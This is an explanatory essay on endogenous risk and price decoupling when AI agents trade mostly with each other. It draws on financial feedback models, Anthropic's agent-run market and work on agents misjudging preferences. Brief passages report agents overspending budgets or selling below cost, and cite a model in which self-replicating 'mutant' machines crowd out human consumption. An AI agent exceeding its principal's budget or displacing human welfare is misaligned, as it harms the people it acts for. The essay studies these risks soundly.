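# Endogenous risk when AI agents transact mainly with other AI agents

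## What endogenous risk is and what decoupling means

Endogenous risk is risk that the participants in a system create by reacting to one another. Economists use the term mostly for financial markets and contrast it with the risk of an exogenous shock, a disturbance from outside the system such as a war, a harvest failure or a false news report. A good harvest that makes wheat cheaper is an exogenous shock. If holders of wheat then see the price drop and hurry to sell, they push the price down further, and that second fall is endogenous. Many episodes combine the two, with an outside event starting the movement and the participants' responses determining how far it goes.

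The economists Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, argued that endogenous risk, which arises within the system, does the greatest damage in finance. It requires that people react to their surroundings and that their actions change those surroundings. They compared exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system, to roulette, and endogenous risk to poker. Bets at roulette don't affect where the ball lands, so a player can estimate the odds from past spins. In poker the outcome depends on what the other players do, so past hands are a much poorer guide. In their view, banks' risk managers were treating endogenous risk as if it were exogenous. That does little harm in calm markets but fails in a crisis, when risk management has to work.

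### The Millennium Bridge

Their main illustration is a footbridge. London opened the Millennium Bridge, which spans 325 metres across the Thames, on 10 June 2000. Within moments it was swaying so hard that some people clung to the rails, and it was closed for more than 18 months. The bridge could bear the crowd's weight. A walker pushes down with about 250 newtons twice a second, and sideways with about a tenth of that force, completing one left-right cycle each second. Among thousands of people walking at random, the sideways pushes should cancel out, and the chance that everybody falls into step by luck is almost zero.

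Danielsson and Shin pointed out that people on the bridge fall into step because they all respond to its movement, so the odds of their doing so by chance are the wrong thing to calculate. When the deck moves, everyone shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further and makes them shift again, harder. A gust of wind may start the sway, but the sway keeps growing after the gust has passed, and with enough people on the bridge, an event that looked impossible becomes close to certain. In later tests, the bridge's engineers found that the movement grew only slightly with each added walker up to 156 people, but ten more made it grow far faster. According to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an engineering account of the repair, many other bridges would move the same way under similar crowds.

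Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) corrected part of this story in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*. They reviewed the records of at least 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds and found scant evidence that people had walked in step. The most definitive study estimated that 20% of the crowd kept time with the bridge. They argue that when people do fall into step, the sway causes it. The sway grows because each person trying to stay upright feeds a little energy, on average, into the sideways motion. Every bridge has some natural damping, c₀, which makes a sway die away. Each walker changes the damping by an average amount σ, so with N walkers the total is c₀ + Nσ. Over a wide range of walking speeds and bridges, σ is negative, so once N passes −c₀/σ the total falls below zero and any small sway grows. In their simulations, the walkers affect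 each other only through the movement of the deck.

Danielsson and Shin thought endogenous risk most likely where traders share an orthodoxy and hold similar positions, and they accepted treating risk as exogenous where opinions and positions differ. On the corrected account of the bridge, it can become unstable when people's separate reactions push, on average, in the direction it is already moving, even if nobody copies anyone else or moves in step. This is only an analogy for markets, but if it holds, traders using quite different models could still make a market unstable, provided most of them sell when prices fall.

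### Prices, feedback and borrowed money

Fundamental value is what a thing is worth from its real payoffs or uses, apart from what someone else may pay for it later. A share's fundamental value comes from the earnings the firm will eventually pay out, and a bicycle's comes from riding it. When a price drops below fundamental value, people who know the value tend to buy, which lifts the price again. This is negative feedback, a reaction that works against a change, whereas positive feedback pushes the change further in the same direction. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a simple case of positive feedback in which a price starts to rise, AI agents and human traders who follow price trends buy because of the rise, and their buying lifts the price further.

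How far positive feedback runs depends on the loop gain, which is the size of each round of reaction relative to the round before. If £100 of selling prompts £50 more, that prompts £25, and so on, the selling totals about £200. If £100 prompts another £100 or more, the selling continues until something else stops it. Market liquidity is the amount that people can trade without moving the price far. When it is low, the same sale moves the price more and provokes a bigger reaction, which raises the loop gain.

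Borrowing can raise the gain considerably. Traders often buy an asset with borrowed money and pledge it to the lender as collateral. The margin is the part of the price they must pay themselves. Suppose a trader holds £100 of shares on a 20% margin, so £20 is her own money and £80 is the lender's. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth £90 and only £10 of that is hers. The lender then demands more cash, which is called a margin call. If she has none, she must sell £40 of shares to get back to 20%. Her sale lowers the price for everyone else who borrowed against the same shares, and some of them get margin calls too. Economists have built formal models of this feedback loop.

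### A purchase with an agent on each side

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, pricing or approving, with authority delegated to it by a person or firm, called its principal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent similarly, as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools as needed to reach specific goals. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over a longer period.

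When people delegate to an agent, they can't write down in advance what they would choose in every situation, so the agent has to decide the remaining cases itself. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to an agent with a contract between two firms, which can never cover every case.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with agents on both sides of each purchase. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long classified market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. An agent for each person then posted listings, looked for matches, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking that person for approval. The employees took part again only at the end, to hand over the goods. In one exchange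 the seller's agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled at $65.

An agent-to-agent market is one in which most transactions have an AI agent on both sides. Only some markets with AI in them are like this. Microsoft's page *Magentic Marketplace*, which introduces a simulated market, distinguishes one-sided markets, in which only the customers or only the businesses use agents, from two-sided ones. The paper *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents the simulation, a two-sided market in which assistant agents represent consumers and service agents represent competing businesses.

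### Decoupling and how to measure it

Decoupling is a persistent gap between what a market or workflow reports and the reality that the report is meant to track. Call the true state F and the reported state S. The tracking error is the average size of the gap over n days, trades or pieces of work:

tracking error = (1/n) × Σ |S − F|

The vertical bars remove the sign of each error. A price that is £10 too high on Monday and £10 too low on Tuesday therefore has a tracking error of £10, whereas a plain average of the two errors would be zero.

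In a market example, a firm earns £5 a share every year, pays all of it out, and will go on doing so. An investor who wants a 5% return values the share at £100, so F is £100. If the share trades at £96, £103, £101 and £98 on four days, the tracking error is £2.50. If it trades at £130, £135, £128 and £131 while earnings stay the same, the error is £31. If that gap lasts, price and earnings have decoupled.

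Decoupling can also happen in a workflow that involves no prices. Suppose one AI agent writes reports and another approves or rejects them. S is the verdict, 1 for approved and 0 for rejected, and F is 1 if the report is sound and 0 if it is not. Out of 100 reports, the reviewer approves all 80 sound ones and 15 unsound ones. Those 15 verdicts are wrong, so the tracking error is 0.15. Someone who looks only at the 95% approval rate will see no reason to worry, but an agent further down the line that takes approval as proof of quality will build on 15 unsound reports.

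A price that is £60 out on one day in twenty and right on the other nineteen has the same tracking error, £3, as a price that is £3 out every day, so we also need to measure how long gaps last. A bigger problem is that F often can't be observed directly. An experimenter who sets an asset's payouts knows F exactly, but in a real stock market people can only estimate it or wait years for the earnings to come in. A claim that a real price has decoupled is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of F it uses.

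Decoupling and endogenous risk overlap but are not the same. Feedback can push a price far from its value for a few minutes before it recovers, as in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That is endogenous risk with hardly any persistent gap. A gap can also open without feedback. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that buy on behalf of consumers and sometimes misjudge what those consumers want. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move the price and if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If either condition fails, for example because the agents all favour the same marketplace, prices may no longer do so. Mistakes may not be independent in a monoculture, where many agents run on the same few models, data or rules.

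### Volatility, mistakes and fraud

Volatile prices can be accurate. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) divides a price movement into a part that reflects news about fundamentals and a part that comes from feedback among traders. Large moves caused by news are common, for instance when a government publishes economic statistics, and arguably show that the market is working. If a fire destroys a factory and cuts the value of the share above from £100 to £70, a price that drops to £70 within a minute is volatile but has almost no tracking error, whereas a price that stays at £130 has a large error despite having no volatility. The feedback part is the worrying one, and in formal models it can be many times larger than the news that triggered it.

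A single agent's mistake can cost somebody money without any decoupling. One participant in Anthropic's market found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. When *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of simulated consumer purchases, some buyers' agents overspent their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents accepted less than wholesale cost. Each of these errors could happen in a market with only one AI agent. They contribute to decoupling when many agents make them in the same direction, or when other agents treat the bad price as information and act on it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents. They also criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation, which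 would tend to miss this compounding.

Fraud also opens a gap between S and F, but whoever commits it does so deliberately and usually knows the true state. Endogenous decoupling can happen even when every agent honestly reports what it sees, because what it sees is mostly the output of other agents. The two can also combine. A false news report can be the outside shock that starts a round of selling, and an outsider who learns how to influence one widely used model can bias many purchases at once.

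### Why the share of dealings between agents matters

People who buy for themselves do some checking without meaning to. They use the product and find out whether it works. Some know roughly what it should cost and buy when it is cheap. When a price makes no sense to them, many wait, which takes their money out of the feedback for a while. As recently as March 2026, *Agentic AI and consumers*, a paper from Britain's competition regulator, reported that most consumer-facing AI had worked as a tool, leaving users to monitor and act. Each transaction that agents handle on both sides removes one of these people from the process or moves their involvement to a later point.

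The snowboard mistake came to light because a man turned up to collect the snowboard and recognised it. If his agent had resold it to another agent, and that agent to a third, the recorded price would have looked like evidence of demand at every step, even though nobody in the chain wanted a snowboard. Speed can also keep people from catching mistakes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) compares future agent markets with high-frequency trading, in which programs respond to market signals in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to step in.

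The human check has limits. People herd and panic too, and Danielsson and Shin drew their examples from markets full of people. People also don't always notice a bad deal after the fact. When Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, they got worse prices but rated their deals as just as fair as the other participants did. Agents may also be better at some of the checking. They can compare far more offers than a shopper has time for, and Hadfield and Koh expect lower search costs to bring real markets closer to the textbook ideal, apart from the problem with preferences. An agent that has a sound estimate of F and buys when S falls below it supplies negative feedback just as a well-informed person would.

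So the effect could go either way, and we need evidence to tell whether tracking error rises with the share of dealings that have an AI agent on both sides, other things being equal. We also need to know how much of any rise comes from agents reacting to each other, rather than from outside shocks or errors that each agent would have made alone.

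## Models of risk limits and liquidity spirals

Economists worked out most of the theory of endogenous risk for financial markets, largely before AI agents could trade. Their models differ in why people sell into a falling market. Sellers may face a limit on risk, have a lender who wants more collateral, or follow a mechanical rule whose sales other traders mistake for bad news. In every case, a lot depends on the loop gain, written κ (kappa).

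If an outside shock moves the price by Δp₀, and each round of reaction is κ times as large as the one before, the total move is

Δp₀ × (1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …) = Δp₀ / (1 − κ)

The multiplier, 1/(1 − κ), is 2 when κ is 0.5, 5 when κ is 0.8 and 20 when κ is 0.95. When κ is 1 or more, the rounds of selling add up without limit. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derived this formula for automated selling rules in investment accounts, and simulated rounds of selling came within 1% of it. Small errors in κ matter most when κ is high. An estimate of 0.9 ± 0.05, for example, gives a multiplier anywhere from about 7 to 20.

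### A fund with a leverage target

A fund owns assets of 100, financed by 90 of debt and 10 of equity. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 10, and its managers want to keep it there. If the price of the assets falls by 1%, the fund has assets of 99 and equity of 9. At a leverage of 10, that equity supports assets of only 90, so the fund must sell 9.

Suppose each unit it sells lowers the price by 0.05%. Selling 9 takes 0.45% off the price, which costs the fund about 0.4 on its remaining 90 and forces it to sell another 3.6. That leads to a sale of 1.4, then one of 0.5, and the process dies out. With a leverage target of 10, the fund has to sell nine times whatever it has just lost, so the loop gain is

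κ = price impact per unit sold × holdings × (leverage − 1)

Here the gain is 0.0005 × 90 × 9, or about 0.4. It reaches 1 when each unit sold lowers the price by 1/810, or roughly 0.12%. Above that level, the rounds of selling grow at first instead of shrinking. They can't keep growing, because each sale leaves the fund with fewer units on which to lose money. The table compares an impact of 0.05% per unit with one of 0.15%.

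| | Impact 0.05% per unit | Impact 0.15% per unit |
|---|---|---|
| First forced sale | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Second | 3.6 | 10.9 |
| Third | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Total sold | about 15 | about 58 |
| Final fall in price | about 1.7% | about 9% |

The two columns differ only in the depth of the market. Leverage matters just as much. If the fund had started with equity of 20 and a leverage target of 5, the 1% fall would have forced it to sell 4 rather than 9, and κ would have been about 0.2 at the smaller impact.

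There is good evidence that people sell this way. In *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes*, Bian, He and colleagues used records of individual margin accounts from the Chinese crash of 2015 to show that investors sold heavily as their leverage neared the maximum their lenders allowed. Stocks that accounts near that limit held in large amounts fell abnormally far and later recovered, which suggests that forced selling, rather than news about the companies, caused part of the fall.

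### Limits on value-at-risk

The fund's leverage target stayed at 10 throughout. Many banks instead allow themselves less leverage when markets become more volatile, which adds another feedback. They measure risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a small probability over a set period. A bank with a one-day, 1% VaR of £10 million expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. A VaR limit requires the bank to hold enough capital to cover this loss.

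Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, built a market around such a limit. Banks with total capital V hold risky assets worth D, whose returns have volatility σ. VaR is a constant α times the volatility of the whole position, so the limit and the holdings that just satisfy it are

α × σ × D ≤ V, and so D = V / (ασ)

With capital of 10, an α of 2.5 and volatility of 4%, the banks can hold 100. If volatility rises to 5%, they can hold only 80, even though they haven't lost anything yet. Danielsson and colleagues assumed the banks were indifferent to risk, so any caution the banks show comes from the limit.

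Value investors, such as households and pension funds, take the other side of the banks' trades. Their demand is (δ/σ²) × (z − ln P), where P is the price, z is the logarithm of the price they consider normal, and δ measures how much they are willing to trade. They buy when P is low relative to z and sell when it is high. Setting the two groups' demands against each other gives the price:

ln P = z + σV / (αδ)

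The banks choose D according to the volatility they expect. But their trades move P, and therefore help to determine what the volatility will be. In equilibrium the expectation has to be correct, which requires

σ = ησ_z + (V / α²δ) × (σ + V × ∂σ/∂V)

The term ησ_z is fundamental volatility, the amount that outside shocks to the value investors' demand would cause without any banks. Everything after it is endogenous. Part of that comes from banks gaining or losing capital when the price moves, and having to buy or sell as a result. The rest comes from changes in expected volatility as capital changes. Since σ appears on both sides, the solution is a fixed point, a level of volatility that reproduces itself once everybody has reacted to it. Danielsson and colleagues solved for it exactly:

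σ = ησ_z × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x), where x = α²δ / V

Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function, and x compares the size of the value investors with that of the banks. In their example, fundamental volatility is 0.45. As the banks' capital increases from zero, the formula implies that volatility rises to about 0.67 when capital is near 14, then falls back below 0.45 once capital passes about 32. When the banks have almost no capital, their trades are too small to affect the price. The feedback is worst at intermediate levels of capital, where the banks are big enough to move the market but too weak to absorb a loss without selling. When they have plenty of capital, the limit hardly binds, and they absorb other people's selling instead of adding to it.

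Volatility therefore peaks at about one and a half times its fundamental level for any choice of parameters. That is modest next to multipliers of 5 or 20. One reason for caution is that the banks in this model foresee volatility correctly, whereas real risk systems often estimate it from recent price moves. In their 2013 chapter, Danielsson and colleagues suggested building such backward-looking estimates into a richer model, in which the market's history would affect how a crisis unfolds.

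The same chapter covers markets with several assets. If one asset falls for reasons specific to it, the banks lose capital and cut their holdings of all the others too, so the prices of otherwise unrelated assets begin to move together. In the chapter's account, low measured volatility also permits more leverage, and the additional buying keeps prices steady for a while. A risk model that assumes volatility comes from outside the market will therefore tend to underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it during one.

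VaR limits could still be worth having even if they make markets more volatile on ordinary days. Zigrand and Danielsson, in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*, modelled investors who take on too much leverage because others bear part of the cost of a collapse. In their model, risk-sensitive rules can lower the risk to the system as a whole, but they also make markets more volatile and less liquid.

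### Lenders, margins and vanishing liquidity

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, started from a different problem. Some customers need to sell an asset and others need to buy it, but they arrive at different times. Speculators buy from the early sellers and hold the asset until the late buyers turn up, using money that they borrow from financiers. Funding liquidity is how easily they can borrow. With a single asset, a margin of m on each share, a position of x shares and capital of W, their funding constraint is

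m × |x| ≤ W

Brunnermeier and Pedersen define market illiquidity as |p − v|, the distance between the price and fundamental value. This is the same gap that tracking error averages over time. They show that in equilibrium

|p − v| = m × (φ − 1)

where φ is what one more pound of capital is worth to a speculator. If the margin is £20 a share and an extra pound would earn 25p, the price will be £5 away from value. With ample capital φ is 1, and the gap closes. Speculators put their money wherever they earn the most per pound of margin, so a shortage of capital opens gaps in every asset they trade, and the largest gaps in those with the highest margins.

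Financiers choose the margin so that the price will move against the speculator by more than m only about 1% of the time, which is itself a value-at-risk rule. What they know turns out to be crucial. Suppose they know that a share is worth 120 and see it trading at 110 because the late buyers haven't arrived. The price will probably recover, so a speculator who buys at 110 is a safer borrower than usual, and they lower the margin. But financiers who see only prices can't tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news. They set margins by the size of recent price moves:

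m = σ̄ + θ̄ × |Δp|

Here σ̄ is the margin in a quiet market, and θ̄ reflects how much a big move today raises the odds of a big move tomorrow. A shortage of buyers that deepens a fall now raises the margin, at the moment when speculators are most needed. (If it happens to offset good news, so that the price moves less, the margin falls.)

Their numerical example shows how abrupt the result can be. A share has traded at 130, and bad news cuts its value to 120. Customers want to sell 30 shares at that price, and the speculators have capital of 900. For moderate price moves, lenders who see only prices ask for a margin per share of about 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × |Δp|), where Δp is the change from 130. At 120 the margin is about 30, so the speculators can carry just enough shares to meet customers' sales. If the price slips to 110, the margin rises to 37 and the speculators can carry only 24 shares,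 while customers still want to sell nearly 28, so the price has to keep falling.

The price settles at about 94, because by then the drop is so large that lenders suspect a shortage of buyers and relax the margin. If they never suspected this, the same equations would put the price near 36. So there are two stable outcomes, one with the share at 120 and no illiquidity and another with it at about 94. If the speculators lose 150 of their 900 on other business, they can no longer support a price of 120, and only the illiquid outcome remains. As their capital declines, there must be a point at which a tiny further loss makes the price jump downward. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this jump to explain why liquidity can suddenly disappear after a small loss.

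Once the market is illiquid, a further loss of £1 by the speculators lowers the price by

1 / (k − l), where k = 2m / (γσ²) and l = x₀ − x₁ × ∂m/∂p

In k, γ is the customers' risk aversion, so 1/k is the price fall if margins stay constant and the speculators held no shares beforehand. All the amplification comes from l. Its x₀ is the number of shares the speculators already owned. Those shares lose value as the price drops, which forces more sales and produces the loss spiral. The other part of l multiplies the speculators' current position, x₁, by the rise in margins as the price drops, which produces the margin spiral. Brunnermeier and Pedersen expand the fraction into a series in which each term is one more round of the loop, so the loop gain is l/k.

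Together, the two spirals amplify a shock by more than the sum of their separate effects. If each contributes 0.4 to κ, either one alone gives a multiplier of about 1.7, so feedback adds about two-thirds of the original shock. Both at once give κ = 0.8 and a multiplier of 5, so feedback adds four times the original shock.

A borrower that prepares for higher margins may still be caught in a liquidity spiral. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had estimated that margins on some top-rated mortgage securities could rise from 2% to 10% in a crisis, and it had fixed the margins on many of its loans for several weeks ahead. Other firms with similar positions had not fixed theirs. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, those firms' margins rose, the spiral escalated, and fourteen banks took over the fund in September 1998.

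### Selling that looks like news

Gennotte and Leland (1990) tried to explain the crash of October 1987 in *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes*. They studied hedgers who use portfolio insurance, a rule that sells shares as the price falls and buys them as it rises to cap losses. They found that a price can drop discontinuously without lenders or a risk limit, even when few investors follow such a rule.

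A simplified version by Ozsoylev (2008), in *Amplification and asymmetry in crashes and frenzies*, makes the algebra easier to follow. Let h(p) be the number of shares that the hedgers sell at price p, which goes up as p goes down. Let l now stand for other sales that have nothing to do with news, and let A be the fall in price that persuades the remaining traders to take one more share. The market clears when

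p + A × h(p) = E − A × l

where E is an average of what those traders think the share is worth. If the hedgers sell |h′| more shares for each £1 fall, then one extra share sold by anybody else lowers the price by A/(1 − κ), with κ = A × |h′|. This is the same multiplier again. As long as κ stays below 1 there is one price for each combination of news and sales. If κ exceeds 1 over some range, several prices can satisfy the equation, and a very small change in news or selling can then send the price from a high solution to a low one without stopping in between. Gennotte and Leland define a crash as a jump of this kind.

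Unlike Ozsoylev's traders, those in Gennotte and Leland's explanation of the crash don't know how much hedging there is, and this makes A larger. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth £100 and sees it at £98. If she knows that a rule forced the sale, she still values the share at £100 and finds the £2 discount attractive. If she thinks the sellers may have heard bad news, she might cut her estimate to £99. She then sees a discount of only £1 and buys half as many shares. If everyone reasons this way, the price has to fall twice as far to find buyers for the same sale, so A doubles and κ doubles with it, for example from 0.4 to 0.8.

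One way to prevent the confusion is to announce mechanical trades in advance, which traders call sunshine trading. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article on an investment firm's website, advocates of sunshine trading think it could steady the market because fewer large orders would come as a surprise, and they cite US Treasury auctions as a success. Critics worry that others would trade ahead of the announced sale and push the price down before it happens.

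The mistake can also inflate a price. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) examines the buying that portfolio insurers do in a rising market. If other traders underestimate how much insurance there is, they take some of this buying as a sign of good news, and the share trades above its value. The price drops when they learn how much insurance there really is. This case may matter more for decoupling, because the gap lasts as long as the misunderstanding does, and nothing dramatic need happen to alert anyone.

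### What carries over to agents without debt

Most AI agents that buy or sell for people won't have borrowed money to do it, so they can't get margin calls. Without margin calls, the margin spiral can't operate, and neither can the part of the loss spiral that comes from lenders. An investor with no debt has a leverage of 1, which makes κ zero in the formula for the fund, so a fall in price doesn't force her to sell.

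A selling rule can bring the loop back without any borrowing. Suppose an agent manages an unborrowed account of 100, all in shares. Its instructions are to hold shares worth ten times the amount by which the account exceeds a floor of 90. After a 1% fall the account is worth 99 and the excess is 9, so the agent sells 9 of shares to bring its holding down to 90. The indebted fund sold the same amount, and the agent's later sales will also match the fund's. With a floor of 67 and a multiple of 3, the agent would sell only about 2. Similarly, an agent that holds fewer shares whenever measured volatility rises has much the same demand as a bank with a VaR limit, though no regulator or lender requires it.

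The effect of common signals also carries over to AI agents. If many agents use the same price feed and the same estimate of volatility, they will sell at about the same time, whether or not their principals have debts. The inference problem in Gennotte and Leland's model requires only that some agents act on a rule and that others, who can't see the rule, treat the resulting price as information.

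All of these models also depend on thin outside demand, meaning too few people ready to buy when the rest are selling. In *Liquidity and Market Crashes*, Huang and Wang derived this from the cost of being in the market all the time. Traders' needs in their model offset each other exactly, but traders don't all turn up at the same moment, and this mismatch causes bursts of selling large enough to crash the market without any market-wide shock. A market that people have left to their agents might be thin if those people check in only occasionally. It might equally be deeper than before, because software can watch for bargains at almost no cost.

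The gain may be low for investors without debt. Kohli calculated it for automated advisers whose clients have not borrowed. In a stressed case, where every account followed a risk rule and price impact rose in proportion to sales, the estimated κ was only 0.06, which adds about 6% to a shock. In practice, price impact seems to grow roughly with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. The gain then falls as a sell-off grows, which limits the cascade. These estimates are for large, liquid stocks, however, and we can infer little from them about a small market for used goods or freelance work.

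These models fit shopping agents even less well. An agent that buys a bicycle for somebody to ride has no position to liquidate, and nothing forces it to trade if the price looks wrong. Feedback could still arise if the agent treats other agents' purchases as evidence of quality.

### Why patient buyers may not stop the fall

Investors with cash and patience should buy a share that trades far below its value, and the models include such buyers as value investors, late customers or the traders who buy from the hedgers. Having more of them reduces price impact and lowers κ. With enough of them, volatility in the bank model returns to its fundamental level. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price returns to value by construction when the last customer arrives. People disagree about how much patient money there is and how quickly it arrives.

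The best-known reasons for doubt come from the literature on limits to arbitrage, which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny began in 1997. Arbitrage here means buying underpriced assets and selling overpriced ones. Professional arbitrageurs mostly use other people's money. Suppose a fund pays £90 for shares worth £100 and the price drops to £80. The fund was right about the value and now has an even better opportunity, but its clients see a loss of 11% and some withdraw their money. The fund then has to sell at £80, which pushes the price down further. Brunnermeier and Pedersen make a parallel argument about lenders and add that speculators who foresee trouble hold back some of their capital. In their model, the price can therefore be below value even when nobody has reached a funding limit.

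Buyers who don't depend on clients or lenders may hesitate too. In *Liquidity and Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2002), each investor fears having to sell after a run and before prices recover, so each has a reason to sell now, as depositors do in a bank run. Ebrahimy (2019) showed that prices can collapse even with a fairly large pool of natural buyers, because each of them waits for a lower price. According to *The Paradox of Financial Fire Sales*, people with plenty of money but little knowledge of an asset stay away when the experts run out of funds. Without the experts' trades, the price is a less reliable guide to value, so the outsiders can't tell whether a low price is a bargain.

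If this last explanation is right, informed buyers should make a difference, and there is evidence that they do. *Fire Sales and Information Advantage* compared how stocks fared in a crisis according to who had owned them beforehand. Stocks with more bank-affiliated foreign owners, whom the study found to be better informed, stayed more liquid and had fewer extreme falls. The comparison can't rule out that these owners had picked more resilient stocks to begin with.

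Kyle and Obizhaeva offer an explanation of large crashes that needs much less feedback. They examined five crashes and argued that economists had underestimated how far a big sale moves the price. When they measure time in market events instead of seconds, sales that looked too small to cause a crash turn out to be large enough. If they are right, some of the fall that spiral models explain by repeated rounds of selling was the direct effect of the first round. But a larger price impact also raises κ, so their argument doesn't make the spirals less likely.

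Automated traders could do some of the buying that is missing in a sell-off. Colliard's *Catching falling knives* models high-frequency traders who study the flow of orders instead of the companies. They can often recognise when selling pressure, not news, has pushed a price down, and they then buy, which makes brief crashes less likely. Over a longer period, their trades obscure the information in other people's trades, so prices take longer to reach fundamental value. A market with many such traders might have fewer sudden drops but more small, persistent pricing errors.

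## Models of markets in which AI agents are the traders

The models so far work the same way whether the sellers are people or programs. A newer and smaller literature examines what changes when the traders are AI agents, which may misjudge what their principals want or act on rules that people can't follow. Most of this work consists of argument and simple algebra. It can show the direction of an effect and what the effect depends on, but not its size in a real market, because any numbers are illustrative.

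### When agents misjudge what people want

An AI agent that shops for someone has an imperfect picture of what she wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that, at given prices, she may simply end up with the wrong goods, as if she had made the mistake herself. Prices will also be wrong unless their two conditions hold: buyers are small, and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero.

A small example shows why. Suppose 10,000 people buy coffee through agents, and 80,000 bags are for sale each year. At a price of £p, each person would want a − p bags, where a measures how much that person likes coffee and averages 20. The average buyer has to take 8 bags for the market to clear, so the price is £12. Now let each agent get its principal's a wrong by some amount e. The price becomes

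p = 20 + ē − 8 = 12 + ē

where ē is the average of all the mistakes. If they are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 4, then ē is typically about 4/√10,000, or 0.04. The price is out by 4p. Many people still get several bags too many or too few, so an accurate price is no proof that the agents are serving anyone well.

Suppose instead that every agent overestimates a by 3, perhaps because they all run on a model whose training data about coffee came from advertisements. The price is now £15, and it would still be £15 with ten million buyers. Sales stay at 80,000 bags, so the error can't be detected from the sales figures. Even if the mistakes average zero in the long run, a correlation of just 0.04 between any two agents' mistakes makes the typical price error about 80p, twenty times the error with independent mistakes. The correlations between real models have to be measured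 by experiment.

The other condition fails when one buyer is large. If a chain of cafés accounts for 30% of demand and its agent overestimates by £4, that mistake adds £1.20 to the price.

Distorted prices can leave buyers better off. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what people want and what agents choose lowers market prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the agents' mistakes. At the other extreme, an earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero while economic activity continues. People would very likely notice before consumption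 reached zero, but the model shows that a price system can keep operating without serving any final consumer.

### Prices that people can't read

Economists usually assume that traders know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), presented at the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026, considers what happens when traders don't share those terms. Brunnermeier uses "asymmetric understanding" to describe a situation in which one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads the first. AI agents have learned from a vast amount of human writing, but people have nothing comparable from which to learn about the agents.

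His example is a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators took for a mistake. They worked out its value only later, which ended the asymmetry for that move, so the condition need not be permanent.

In a market where AI agents are the traders, people would first lose information they now get from prices. Suppose a share rises by £4. An investor who knows that other traders bid £2 more for every 1% they add to their profit forecasts can infer that they have added about 2%. She can't infer this if the buyers are agents whose rules nobody can put into human terms, because the rise might come from profit news, from a rule that buys when volatility drops, or from several agents reacting to one another.

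The investors in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash had a milder version of this problem. They knew what portfolio insurance was but not how much of it was in use, and they could have learned that from an announcement. Publishing a neural network's parameters would not help in the same way.

One might object that if high prices have reliably come before high profits, she can rely on that pattern without knowing the rule that produces it. Brunnermeier accepts this for things that don't adapt. Doctors used aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it works, and the explanation didn't change how they prescribed it. He thinks agents are different because their behaviour shifts with retraining, new instructions and what they expect others to do. The argument depends on whether the link between price and value changes faster than people can relearn it, which he leaves open.

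A price can be accurate even if people can't interpret it. But when it becomes inaccurate, the people who might correct it are less likely to try. To buy into a falling market, a trader needs to know roughly why it is falling. If she can't tell forced selling from bad news, and may have to sell again within weeks, buying is a gamble on what the agents will do next. Brunnermeier expects people in this position to stop absorbing shocks and sometimes to amplify them, and he expects the less well equipped to leave the market. In the models of the previous section, fewer willing buyers would mean a larger price impact and a higher κ.

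If most trading is already between AI agents, a few confused humans won't make much difference, and other agents will have to absorb any shocks. By Brunnermeier's definition, there is no asymmetry between two AI traders that can't understand each other, because the incomprehension is mutual. Copies of the same model might understand each other rather well, but they would probably also make the same errors.

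He calls all this speculative and describes it as a bad scenario to prepare for. He expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh the risks, and he leaves the formal model to later work.

### Separate venues, halts and kill switches

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to split the market into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for the fast trading that AI dominates. If the fast venue broke down, people could still trade in the slow one and would not be out of practice. He compares this to watertight compartments in a ship. The split would reduce liquidity and risk sharing on ordinary days.

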